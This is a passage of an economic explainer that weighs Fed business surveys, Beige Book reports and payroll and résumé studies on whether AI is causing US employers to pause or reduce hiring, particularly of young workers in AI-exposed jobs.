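### What if the uncertainty lasts for years?

Waiting makes sense if the company will soon know more about AI, but it may not. Reyes argued that uncertainty about a technology tends to accumulate because each advance raises new questions, whereas an election or a court ruling settles something on a known date. A company that puts off hiring until it understands AI could wait for years, losing the work a new employee would have done.

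The theory supports this objection. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision", because waiting gains nothing. Suppose the analyst in the worked example earns the company a surplus of 15 a year until the answer arrives, and the later outcomes stay the same. If the answer takes two years, waiting costs 30 and saves only 20, so the company should hire now. Waiting breaks even at 16 months, so Shin's pause of up to a year would be reasonable for this company, but a pause of several years would be a mistake.

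If a company needs people to learn what AI can do, a hiring freeze could also prolong the uncertainty that was supposed to justify it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that holding off on hiring to see whether AI pays off "is not a neutral act", because companies were buying AI while cutting the middle managers and human resources staff who would have to make it work. Similarly, in Tewari's model, a company that only waits learns about progress elsewhere but gains no skill in using AI itself.

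The best reply is that a company only needs to know whether AI can do a particular job well enough, and it may learn that from a pilot lasting a few months. Individual employers could settle their own questions and begin hiring again even if general uncertainty about AI lasted for decades. Only some would find the next model good enough to reopen the question.

Lasting uncertainty can also slow hiring without stopping it. In McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the value of a project keeps changing, so an investor always learns something by waiting a little longer. The investor eventually goes ahead, but only when the expected benefits are well above the costs. With plausible numbers, the benefits may have to be twice the costs. A company facing a hiring cost of $30,000 would then hold off until the job looked worth $60,000. It would fill its most valuable jobs promptly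 but leave marginal ones empty.

This answers the objection but changes the forecast. If uncertainty about AI is brief, hiring should fall and then rebound, as it did in Bloom's simulation. If the uncertainty persists, hiring should continue at a reduced rate, without a sudden rebound. That slowdown would be much harder to distinguish from AI replacing workers.

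## What have the Kansas City Fed's own surveys and research found?

Every month, the Kansas City Fed surveys businesses in the Tenth District, the employers Schmid was describing. In January 2026, very few reported that AI had reduced their need for workers, though their answers gave more support to the narrower claim that some businesses were rethinking whom to hire. A month later, two of the bank's researchers concluded that slow sales and uncertainty had held back hiring in Oklahoma more than structural change had.

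### The January surveys

Between 14 and 20 January, the bank asked companies how their demand for labor had changed over the past year "due to structural factors (not short-term economic conditions)". The Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Services Activity Rose Modestly in January* (2026) gives the answers from 106 service businesses, and its *Tenth District Manufacturing Activity Was Unchanged in January* (2026) gives those from 113 factories. The table's last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of firms, assuming that every respondent answered the question.

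| Structural change in demand for labor | Services | Manufacturing | Firms in both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no change | 61% | 57% | 129 |
| Increased | 17% | 17% | 37 |
| Reduced | 11% | 14% | 28 |
| Shifted toward different skills or roles | 7% | 7% | 15 |
| Still evaluating | 4% | 6% | 11 |

Firms could say they needed fewer workers because of changes in how they were organized or because of automation and AI. The bank did not publish a separate figure for AI, but its charts appear to list the answers from most to least common, and AI comes last in both, after "still evaluating". If so, the share of firms citing AI was no more than about 4 percent in services and 6 percent in manufacturing, or around 11 firms out of 219, and may have been close to zero.

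If four of 106 randomly chosen firms give an answer, the true share among all firms could be from about 1 to 9 percent, a small minority even at the high end. The firms that reply to a Fed survey may also differ from those that don't.

The last two answers in the table are closest to the pause Schmid described. About 26 firms, or 12 percent, had shifted toward different skills or were still evaluating. That is enough to justify "some businesses", but the question covered every kind of structural change, so some of these firms may not have had AI in mind. More firms, about 37, said that structural changes had increased their demand for labor.

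The results are harder to reconcile with Schmid's remark, made on the second day of the survey, that almost every firm he had talked to was weighing new employees against AI. Both could be true if companies consider AI whenever they discuss staffing but doing so has little effect on how many workers they want.

In October 2025, 55 percent of 114 service businesses in the district said AI had not affected their strategy or plans, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Services Activity Fell Slightly in October* (2025). Another 23 percent had expanded their use of AI since the start of the year, and 13 percent had begun using it. Among 122 manufacturers, 67 percent reported no effect, according to the bank's *Tenth District Manufacturing Activity Rose Further in October* (2025). A company whose plans AI has not affected can't be postponing hires because of it, so fewer than half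 of the service businesses could have been doing so that autumn. The proportion may have been higher by March, because AI was improving quickly.

In comments sent in with the October survey, one service business reported a hiring freeze but blamed it on a steep fall in sales. Another wrote that a job posting now brought in 400 responses, when two years earlier it would have been lucky to get five.

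Companies that are waiting for more information about AI have a reason to hire temporary workers, and the bank's surveys allow a rough test of whether they did. Its index of part-time and temporary employment is the percentage of firms reporting an increase minus the percentage reporting a decrease. The Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Services Activity Fell in August* (2026) puts the index for service businesses at −10 in January compared with a year earlier, and between −6 and 5 from February to August. If many firms were waiting, the index should have been higher. The test is rough because the index combines temporary with part-time jobs and covers restaurants as well as offices.

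Total employment at service businesses was recovering when Schmid spoke. The Kansas City Fed's monthly employment index for these businesses had fallen in November 2025 to its lowest level since April 2020, according to *Tenth District Services Activity Declined Moderately in November*. By March 2026 the index was positive, meaning more firms were adding workers than cutting them. It then fluctuated around zero until August.

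### Hiring in Oklahoma

Cortney Cowley and Chase Farha of the Kansas City Fed used the surveys to investigate why hiring had slowed in Oklahoma. The state's hires rate peaked at just over 5.5 percent in 2022, when oil prices were high. It fell to 3.1 percent in the second half of 2025 and ended the year below the national rate, which it had usually exceeded.

In November 2025 the bank asked firms what was restraining their hiring most. Nearly a third of those in Oklahoma chose low expected sales growth, and nearly a fifth chose uncertainty. Sixteen percent chose a shortage of workers with the right skills, down from more than 30 percent in November 2019, when hiring was also low.

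Cowley and Farha found that none of the Oklahoma firms surveyed in January reported needing fewer workers because of automation or AI. When the bank asked what part AI played in their approach to labor, 38 percent said it made existing workers more productive, only 5 percent said it substituted for workers who were hard to hire, and most said it played no part.

When the Kansas City Fed (2026) announced the study on 11 February, Cowley concluded that the business cycle had so far contributed more to the slowdown than structural reductions in the need for labor. Just over three weeks later, headlines paraphrased Schmid as saying that the labor market's strain was structural, not cyclical. He was talking about the whole country, and about retirement as well as technology, but the bank's evidence from Oklahoma suggested that companies' weaker demand for workers there was more cyclical than structural.

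The answers that Cowley and Farha list for the November question do not include AI, so a company that was holding off on hiring because of AI would probably have chosen "uncertainty", which they count as a business-cycle factor. Some of what they call cyclical could therefore be the pause Schmid described. Even if every firm that chose uncertainty was worried about AI, low expected sales would still have been the more common restraint on hiring.

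The study also gives no sample size. If Oklahoma supplied a seventh of the responses in January, the 5 percent of firms using AI as a substitute would be only one or two. Hiring in the state tends to follow oil prices and drilling, so it is an imperfect guide to hiring in Denver or Kansas City.

Other survey answers are more consistent with a hiring pause. In November, 71 percent of the Oklahoma firms had not reduced their headcount over the previous three months, but that figure includes 27 percent that had cut hours or job openings instead. Cowley suggested that companies were "potentially reevaluating specific roles as they are vacated", which is close to Schmid's account of employers asking what skills they need. This was Cowley's tentative interpretation, and the firms had not reported it themselves.

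### The Beige Book

Two days before Schmid's remark, the Federal Reserve published an edition of the Beige Book, its regular summary of what businesses tell its 12 regional banks. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) of 4 March, about a quarter of the firms it surveyed considered the supply of labor their main concern, and firms were investing more in AI and other technologies in response. Most were using these tools to coordinate work and remove bottlenecks rather than to replace workers.

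These companies turned to AI after they had trouble finding workers, whereas Schmid described companies that stopped looking for workers while they were thinking about AI. But one sentence in the same entry does support him. It reported that expected demand for labor was continuing to soften "as labor substitution options increase". He may well have had reports like these in mind on 6 March.

Earlier entries contain a few signs that AI was already reducing the need for workers. In October 2025 the Kansas City Fed reported that some professional service companies had made larger layoffs because AI reduced the number of people they needed. Replacing existing workers goes further than anything Schmid described in March. In November the Kansas City Fed heard that employers were training current workers instead of hiring more, and in January it heard that small businesses cutting their marketing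 budgets were often using AI in place of consultants. Those consultants lost work, but dropping a consultant is not the same as cancelling a hire.

Reports from employers became more varied after Schmid's remark. In April, one employer told the Kansas City Fed that it was filling vacancies with more highly skilled people at no extra cost. It may have been redefining the skills it wanted, or better applicants may simply have been available. In June, firms told the Kansas City Fed that they were sending more office work abroad because labor at home was scarce and expensive. Foreign providers had also become more competitive in accounting, medical transcription and database management by adopting AI quickly. AI can therefore lead to job losses in Kansas even at employers that have never used it.

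By July, factories were competing for machine operators and welders, according to the Kansas City Fed. In September it reported that a lack of available workers was the main limit on growth and that several firms had fewer employees than they wanted. A widespread hiring pause would be hard to reconcile with this, since these employers were trying to hire and failing.

In the Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Beige Book* of 25 November 2026, firms described a mismatch between workers' skills and those that newly created jobs required, including AI skills. Most firms were training their existing employees to work with AI, and the technology had had little effect on employment levels. Some employers had apparently answered the question Schmid attributed to them in March, and had created new jobs as a result.

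The Beige Book is useful for learning what reasons employers give, but it rarely includes numbers, so "some professional service companies" might mean three firms or thirty. The bank also doesn't ask the same people the same questions each time, so a topic can disappear from one edition to the next even if nothing has changed.

### Producing more without adding workers

In Reykjavik in May, Schmid said many companies were excited about producing more without adding staff. In August the Kansas City Fed asked 101 service businesses what had mainly helped them do that. Lower turnover was the most common answer, at 38 percent, followed by technology at 31 percent. Another 27 percent said they had not managed to produce more without adding workers, and 3 percent credited outsourcing.

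Each percentage point represents about one firm, so the gap between turnover and technology is only seven firms. "Technology" also includes software and machinery unrelated to AI, so the share crediting AI was probably lower than 31 percent. One respondent commented that, as a small business, it could not afford to invest in AI.

Lower turnover can reduce hiring even where AI plays no part, and it also lets a company get more work from people who know the job. The August answers are not entirely consistent, since only 28 percent of the businesses reported lower turnover than was typical for them, but 38 percent said reduced turnover was the main reason they could produce more. Some may have been comparing this year with an unusually bad one.

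Manufacturers had reported something similar in December. About a third said productivity had risen over the past year, and 15 percent said it had fallen, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Manufacturing Activity Was Mostly Unchanged in December* (2025). More reported a fall in turnover than a rise. One manufacturer wrote that software developed in-house was making its machine operators more productive, but that AI had not yet produced gains that justified the investment.

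The bank's economists have also studied national productivity. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 percent a year in the 2010s. AI is an obvious possible cause because ChatGPT came out near the start of the faster period. To see how much of the speedup AI could explain, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, compared productivity in each industry with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI.

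The answer depends on whether we measure how fast an industry's productivity grows or how much that growth adds to the national figure. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive adds 0.2 percentage points. One that makes up 10 percent of the economy and becomes 3 percent more productive adds 0.3 points, even though its productivity grew much less.

Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, on average by about 2 percentage points more per year for each 10-percentage-point difference in AI use. But AI use accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries, and less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers reported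 using AI.

The gains were also uneven. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added them up. The industries making up the first 64 percent of the economy contributed nothing on balance, because declines in some cancelled out gains in others. All of the net growth came from the remaining 36 percent.

This is why Schmid could say on 31 March that AI was not the main cause of faster productivity growth. The Kansas City Fed economists caution that productive industries may adopt AI more readily, so the link between AI use and faster growth does not prove that AI caused it. Their figures also end in mid-2025, and AI's contribution may have grown since.

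The study is mainly evidence against the idea that AI is replacing new hires. If AI had already allowed companies across the economy to do without new employees, AI use should explain more of the rise in output per hour. The study is little help in judging whether AI is leading companies to pause hiring, since a company gains nothing from AI while it waits.

### What the surveys could miss

None of these surveys asked firms directly whether they had postponed a hire because of AI. In Schmid's defense, the bank also surveys relatively few of the employers most likely to have done so. Only 30 of the 106 service businesses in the January survey provided services to other businesses. In describing its respondents, the bank mentions car dealers, restaurants, tourism, information and professional services, but not banks or insurance companies.

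Office industries (information, finance, and professional and business services) had about 2.3 million jobs in the region's seven states in June 2026, a fifth of the total, according to the Kansas City Fed's *The Tenth District Economic Databook* (2026). The surveys report percentages of firms, so an insurance company with 5,000 employees presumably counts as much as a restaurant with 15. If three large insurers stopped hiring graduates, they would be 3 percent of the responses but perhaps a large share of the entry-level office jobs in a city such as Omaha. Schmid meets executives from large companies, so he could have noticed such a change before it appeared in the surveys.

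The January question could also have missed a pause in hiring because firms were told to leave out short-term economic conditions. A manager who expected to resume hiring in six months might reasonably have answered that nothing structural had changed.

Some of the hires that AI prevents may never have been planned. Suppose an accounting firm with 50 employees would have grown to 52 without AI, but stays at 50 because AI lets its accountants handle more clients. The firm has no vacancy and has laid nobody off, so its managers may honestly report little change in their demand for labor.

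This last possibility supports Schmid's statement in May that AI might be depressing hiring, but a company that never considered hiring anyone hasn't paused hiring. The employers he described in March would know that they had stopped, so a survey is much more likely to find them.

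## What do employers in the rest of the country report?

The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas have asked employers about AI's effect on staffing more directly than the Kansas City Fed did. In August 2026, about 9 percent of service firms around New York said they had hired fewer people because of AI, and almost as many said they had hired more. In a Texas survey that May, about 7 percent of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers. Neither bank asked whether firms had only delayed hiring, so the surveys can't confirm a pause, but they do limit how common one could have been among firms using AI. The Beige Book supports the claim more explicitly. In several editions, the Federal Reserve reported that employers were delaying or pausing hiring because of AI.

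### New York and northern New Jersey

Each August since 2024, the New York Fed has added questions about AI to its surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. In 2025, 40 percent of service firms and 26 percent of manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months, according to the bank's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). A year later the shares were 61 and 51 percent, according to its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The bank does not count firms that use AI only to search for information.

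The bank then reported how the firms using AI had changed their workforces. Its percentages are shares of AI users, a group that grew by half in a year, so they are a poor guide to employers as a whole. Multiplying them by the share of firms using AI gives shares of all firms, which are in the last two columns of the table.

| Service firms' response to AI over the previous six months | AI users, 2025 | AI users, 2026 | All service firms, 2025 | All service firms, 2026 |
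|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Hired more workers | 11% | 13% | 4% | 8% |

Among AI users, the share that had hired fewer people rose only slightly. Among all service firms, the share nearly doubled because many more firms had started using AI. The share among all firms is what matters to someone looking for a job. The bank does not give the number of firms that answered, so part of the increase could be chance. Reports of layoffs have been erratic. In 2024, 10 percent of AI-using service firms said they had laid people off because of AI, compared with 1 percent in 2025.

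The 2026 answers cover roughly February to August, which includes the time of Schmid's remark. Firms counted as hiring fewer workers if they had hired fewer than they would have without AI. That would include employers that left a job open while they worked out what AI could do, as well as those that had permanently given the job to a chatbot. The 15 percent is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of AI-using service firms that were pausing hiring, and the true share was probably lower.

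The layoff figures are evidence only about whether AI is replacing existing workers. They fit Schmid's view in May that AI was reducing hiring more than it was replacing workers. Manufacturers reported even smaller effects. None reported layoffs because of AI in any of the three years, and only a handful had hired fewer people in 2026.

These hiring figures exclude firms that do not use AI, but a firm can put off hiring before it adopts AI. About half of the non-users said their work did not lend itself to AI, so they have little reason to wait. But roughly a quarter said AI was not yet good enough to help their business. If that proportion holds for service firms, about a tenth of all service firms are in this group. Some of these firms may be postponing hires until AI improves, but the New York Fed did not report on their hiring.

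Employers also appear to be redefining the skills they want. In 2025, both the reductions in hiring and the additional hires were concentrated in jobs that require a college degree, and some firms that had cut back on hiring or laid people off were also taking on new workers. Kartik Athreya, the bank's research director, concluded in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (2026) that AI had so far done more to change skill requirements than to eliminate jobs. He relied on the 2025 survey, but the 2026 results are similar.

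Many employers were teaching the new skills to their existing workers. Just over a third of service firms that used AI had retrained workers in each year, mostly to do their current jobs better. This may be one reason a change in skills does not lead to much hiring.

Most firms were still using AI lightly in 2026. Among firms that used it, 17 percent of workers did so at the median service firm and 7 percent at the median manufacturer. About 5 percent of service firms described AI as a major strategic investment. With use this limited, AI is unlikely to have already replaced much of the workforce. Limited use is weaker evidence against a hiring pause, because companies that pause are responding to what they think AI may soon be able to do.

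### Texas

The Dallas Fed surveyed 313 Texas executives between 12 and 20 May 2026, shortly before Schmid spoke in Reykjavik. Two-thirds of their firms were using AI, the same share as in December. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) gives AI users' answers on how AI had affected employment at their firm "on net" and how they expected it to affect employment over the next few years.

| Effect of AI on the firm's need for workers | So far | Approximate number of firms | Expected over the next few years |
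|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 1% | 2 | 4% |
| Changed the type of workers but not the number | 4% | 9 | 20% |
| No effect | 76% | 155 | 38% |
| Decreased | 10% | 21 | 29% |
| Don't know | 8% | 16 | 8% |

Only 203 firms answered the question about AI's effect so far, so while 10 percent of them reported a reduced need for workers, the share among AI users generally could easily be anywhere from 7 to 15 percent. The share does not seem to be rising, since 10 percent of executives also said AI had reduced their need for workers in an earlier Dallas survey, cited in the New York Fed's 2025 article.

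Around New York, nearly as many firms had hired more workers because of AI as had hired fewer, and the New York Fed described the two as offsetting. In Texas, about ten times as many firms reported a reduced need for workers as an increased one. A New York company that hired one AI specialist and did without two clerks could have appeared in both of the bank's groups, whereas a Texas company, asked about the effect "on net," had to choose a single answer. The Texas results suggest that AI's overall effect on hiring was negative, though small, and that the New York results may look balanced partly because of how the bank asked.

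The Texas survey had no obvious answer for a company that was leaving a job open while it studied AI. The company could reasonably have picked "no effect", since it still needed somebody, or "don't know". The question about the next few years is more useful here. Only 8 percent of AI users said they did not know how AI would affect their need for workers. Of the 55 firms that planned to start using AI, just two did not know, and about two-thirds expected no effect.

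If uncertainty about AI were holding up hiring at a large share of Texas companies, more executives should have said they did not know. But a company can have a best guess and still be too unsure to act on it, like the hypothetical one that postponed hiring an analyst. To find such companies, the Dallas Fed would have to ask executives how confident they were in their forecasts.

The executives' written comments show that "delay" can also mean a company expects AI to reduce its need for new workers, not that it is waiting to find out whether AI works. One wholesaler wrote that AI "might delay adding workers" because the company could grow with the staff it had. Another hoped to make its employees more productive so that it would not need to add people as quickly.

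Suppose a company with 20 employees is growing by 5 percent a year and therefore hires one more person each year. AI then gives everyone a one-time 5 percent increase in productivity. The company can skip this year's hire and resume hiring at about its old pace next year. Every later hire happens a year late, and the company always has about one employee fewer than it would have without AI. Its managers might truthfully call this a delay, but hiring won't later rise above its old pace, because the company doesn't need to make up for the hire it skipped.

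A car dealer's comment came closest to Schmid's account. The dealer was spending a lot of time researching AI and did not expect to know how much it mattered "for some time", but did not mention hiring. An executive at a professional services firm expected to hire more people because AI was raising the firm's sales and profits.

Seventy-one percent of firms using AI said that employees who used it were more productive than similar employees who did not. Most of these firms had not concluded that they needed fewer people, perhaps because they had other work for their employees or because the gains were too small to add up to a whole job.

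### The Beige Book since October 2025

The Beige Book draws on open conversations as well as questionnaires, so it can pick up explanations that nobody thought to list in a survey with fixed answers. According to Sutherland's *A Beige Book Turning Point*, the Beige Book's early references to AI were mostly about demand for AI-related services. By 2023, some firms were turning to AI and automation to cover jobs they could not fill.

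According to the October 2025 edition, more employers in most Districts were reducing headcount through layoffs and attrition (Saphir, *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says*). They cited weaker demand, uncertainty and, in some cases, greater investment in AI.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve reported that a few firms had used AI to replace entry-level positions, or had found that it made existing workers productive enough to "curb new hiring". Sutherland saw AI becoming a "structural labor-substitution force in some areas", which is a strong description of what a few firms had said. The same report also described hiring freezes and replacement-only hiring, but did not attribute them to AI.

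The edition of 15 April 2026 best matches Schmid's remark. The Federal Reserve had collected its information by 6 April, a month after he spoke. Most Districts said AI had not yet had a significant effect on overall staffing, but some said that productivity gains from AI had allowed many firms to "delay or reduce hiring". The San Francisco District reported that a few employers had used generative AI to cut costs and "pause new hiring".

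The San Francisco employers used almost the same word as Schmid, but probably for a different reason. Like the Texas wholesalers, they were already using AI and could do without new people for now. Schmid's businesses were pausing because they did not know which skills to hire for. The phrase "delay or reduce hiring" could cover either reason, and it also combines companies that would hire later with companies that had decided not to.

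The April edition also has some evidence that companies are waiting for information. Several Districts reported more demand for temporary or contract workers because firms were cautious about committing to permanent hires. But the Federal Reserve attributed the "wait-and-see posture" of many firms to the war in the Middle East, and did not mention AI in connection with temporary work. If the war and AI were both making employers cautious, the report provides no way to separate their effects.

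AI then became less prominent for a few months. The national summary of 3 June did not name it, although the Kansas City Fed had prepared that edition and Schmid had discussed AI and hiring in Reykjavik five days earlier. The summary described most Districts as low-hire, low-fire environments, and the Kansas City Fed said only that technological and operational changes partly explained mixed demand for professional workers. In July, a few Districts reported that firms were using AI more, either to screen job applicants or to raise productivity. By September, the Federal Reserve was reporting that AI was both increasing and reducing demand for workers.

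The October 2026 edition went further, reporting that firms in five of the 12 Districts had used AI to raise productivity and had then reduced staff through attrition, "delayed hiring", or come to expect that they would create fewer jobs. These details come from *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors. Its headline is stronger than the report it describes, since most Districts saw little or no net change in employment. It is also unclear whether all five Districts had reports of delayed hiring in particular, or as few as one.

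The latest edition was published on 25 November 2026. According to a summary, economyxAI's *November 2026* (2026), eight Districts reported more jobs, but most hiring was to replace people who had left, and many firms were hesitant. This hesitation is consistent with an AI pause, but it had been common for more than a year and had several possible causes.

The change from "a few firms" in November 2025 to firms in five Districts in October 2026 probably reflects a real increase, given how quickly companies were adopting AI. But a different regional bank prepares the national summary each time and decides what to mention. Dallas wrote the November edition, New York the April one and Minneapolis the September one. AI probably dropped out of the June summary more because of these choices than because employers lost interest.

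### Why anecdotes and surveys can disagree

A District can report delayed hiring after hearing about it from only a few companies, so reports from five of the 12 Districts don't show that the practice is common. Suppose each regional bank talks to 100 randomly chosen employers and only 2 percent of employers have delayed hiring because of AI. The chance that a bank hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent, so about ten of the 12 banks would have an example to report. A practice can therefore appear in the Beige Book for almost every District even when surveys find that very few employers have adopted it.

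Surveys have the opposite weakness because they count firms, not jobs. Suppose 100 service firms answer a questionnaire, 15 say they hired fewer people because of AI, and 13 say they hired more. If each of those firms changed its hiring by one person, the net loss is two jobs. But if one of the 15 is a bank that cancelled plans to hire 200 graduates, the net loss is 201, even though the survey's percentages are the same.

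Executives also describe their plans for AI, which have tended to go further than what they later do. In August 2024, roughly 13 percent of service firms in the New York Fed's survey expected to lay off workers because of AI within six months. A year later, 1 percent of those using AI said they had recently done so. In August 2025, 13 percent again expected layoffs, and nearly a quarter of those planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people. The following August, 4 percent of AI users reported layoffs and 15 percent reported hiring fewer people. The New York Fed asked about the coming six months but did not repeat the questions until a year later, so the forecasts and outcomes cover different periods. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for Schmid's evidence from January, since many of the firms weighing new employees against AI may have gone on to hire.

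Executives are probably more tempted to blame AI for a hiring freeze caused by poor sales when speaking to a central banker and other executives than when filling in a form, and the Dallas Fed publishes written comments without names. But some managers have a reason to understate AI's effect. Several of the Texas executives volunteered that AI was not replacing their staff, and one manufacturer's training sessions presented it as "not a replacement for our people". A manager who has been telling employees this may be reluctant to tick a box saying the company needs fewer of them. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

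Few surveys let employers say they are waiting, which is the most important difference for Schmid's claim. The New York Fed asked whether firms had hired fewer workers, and the Dallas Fed asked whether they needed fewer. The Kansas City Fed offered "still evaluating" as an answer in January, but its question covered every kind of structural change. None of the three asked employers whether they had left a job open because they were unsure how AI would change it, or when they expected to fill it.

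## Do payroll and job-posting data show AI reducing hiring?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people for the kinds of work that AI can do. Payroll records and online résumés both show that the decline in young people's employment in this work comes from fewer hires, not from more people leaving. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, and a large Danish study found no effect on earnings or working hours. The data are less clear on whether employers have postponed these hires or given them up.

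### How researchers look for an effect

Nobody can see how many people a company would have hired if chatbots did not exist. Researchers estimate the number by comparing jobs with high and low AI exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists call the method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another:

effect = (exposed jobs after − exposed jobs before) − (other jobs after − other jobs before)

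Suppose a company employed 100 young people in exposed jobs, such as programming, and 100 in jobs that AI can hardly touch, such as repairing machinery. Three years later it has 90 young programmers and 105 young repairers. The estimated effect of AI is

(90 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −15.

The company has ten fewer programmers than before, but the estimated loss is 15 programming jobs. The method assumes that without AI, programming would have grown by five jobs, as repair work did.

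Comparing jobs within one company rules out some explanations other than AI. If the company loses a big customer, it will probably cut both programmers and repairers, so the loss wouldn't explain a difference between them. But the comparison doesn't rule out other causes that hurt programmers more than repairers, as higher interest rates might.

A relative decline also doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, as Darling (2026) pointed out in *The Tinder-ization of the job market* two days before Schmid's remark. The formula would give the same −15 if the company still had 100 programmers and had increased its repairers to 115.

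The main American studies measure exposure using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the AI model GPT-4 judge which tasks in each occupation a language model could take on. The ratings reflect what AI could do, so a job can be rated highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI yet.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most recent figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at companies that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026.

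They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed groups had at the start, they had 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the other groups. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent, so the gap has widened.

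Of every 100 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 57 were in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and 43 were in less exposed jobs. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the age group as a whole had shrunk by only about two workers. If the number in exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the number in less exposed jobs, it would have reached about 63, or 12 more than it did. Workers this young make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, it would come to little more than 1 percent of all the jobs in the sample.

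That is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reported no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew about 6 percent overall during the same period, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. There was no comparable gap between exposed and less exposed jobs among experienced workers.

They then measured hires and departures separately. Since 2022, both have become less frequent at every age and every level of exposure, matching the low-hire, low-fire pattern. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoffs cannot explain the gap. It opened because employers cut hiring of young people more in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones.

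A California tracker of unemployment claims also found no surge among workers in occupations highly exposed to AI through May 2026, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Claims would show layoffs, but they mostly miss graduates who never got a first job.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. But they tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations.

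| What the comparison holds constant | Companies in the data since 2018 (percentage points) | Companies in the data since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Holding an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates constant barely changes the estimate of the gap, even though the gap opened shortly after the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. It remains when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded, so over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

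The table suggests that remote work doesn't explain much of the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs either. It may still explain much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Economists at the New York Fed think it does, because remote work makes beginners harder to train, according to McKinsey Quarterly.

Education is a much more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything else that hurt graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Holding education constant removes about half of the gap in one sample and more than two-thirds in the other. With all three factors held constant, the estimate for the longer-running sample is so imprecise that the true gap could be 19 points or zero.

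Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect hiring through education. Language models are good at the formal, written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so comparing only equally educated occupations could remove part of AI's effect from the estimate. They also found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree. This is a reasonable defense, but the table fits either interpretation.

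A general hiring slowdown could also produce a gap like this, even if AI had no effect. Many people in exposed jobs start work at 22 or later, after college, while many people their age in less exposed jobs were hired at 18 and are already on the payroll. If every employer hires less, the number of young people in exposed jobs falls faster because it depends more on new hires. The number of older workers in the same occupations held up, but that does not rule out a general slowdown, because those workers already had jobs.

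Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They judge that employers have cut hiring of young people for exposed jobs by more than the difference in starting ages would explain. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, though that group is smaller and its numbers vary more.

Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic. The researchers respond that by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so the later decline took them below it. If employers had only been undoing a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped at that point.

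The ADP sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In the new version, the researchers also changed their main measure from an estimate that adjusted for events at each company to the plain comparison of 89 and 110. The adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but are more sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data.

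### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. For their May 2026 revision, they used LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms, from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms were large, making up 3.7 percent of the firms but employing about 16 percent of the workers.

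Until the end of 2022, the number of junior employees followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar break in trend.

An adopter might have hired fewer juniors because its business was doing badly. To allow for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger added a third subtraction, comparing juniors with seniors inside each firm. The relative decline in junior jobs was again about 9 percent. Within adopting firms, the decline was steeper in occupations with high AI exposure.

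Relative to other firms, junior employment at firms that adopted AI declined mainly because they hired far fewer juniors than before. Fewer juniors also left, which on its own would have increased their number, but the drop in hiring was much larger. Promotions to senior jobs rose slightly and explain little of the decline.

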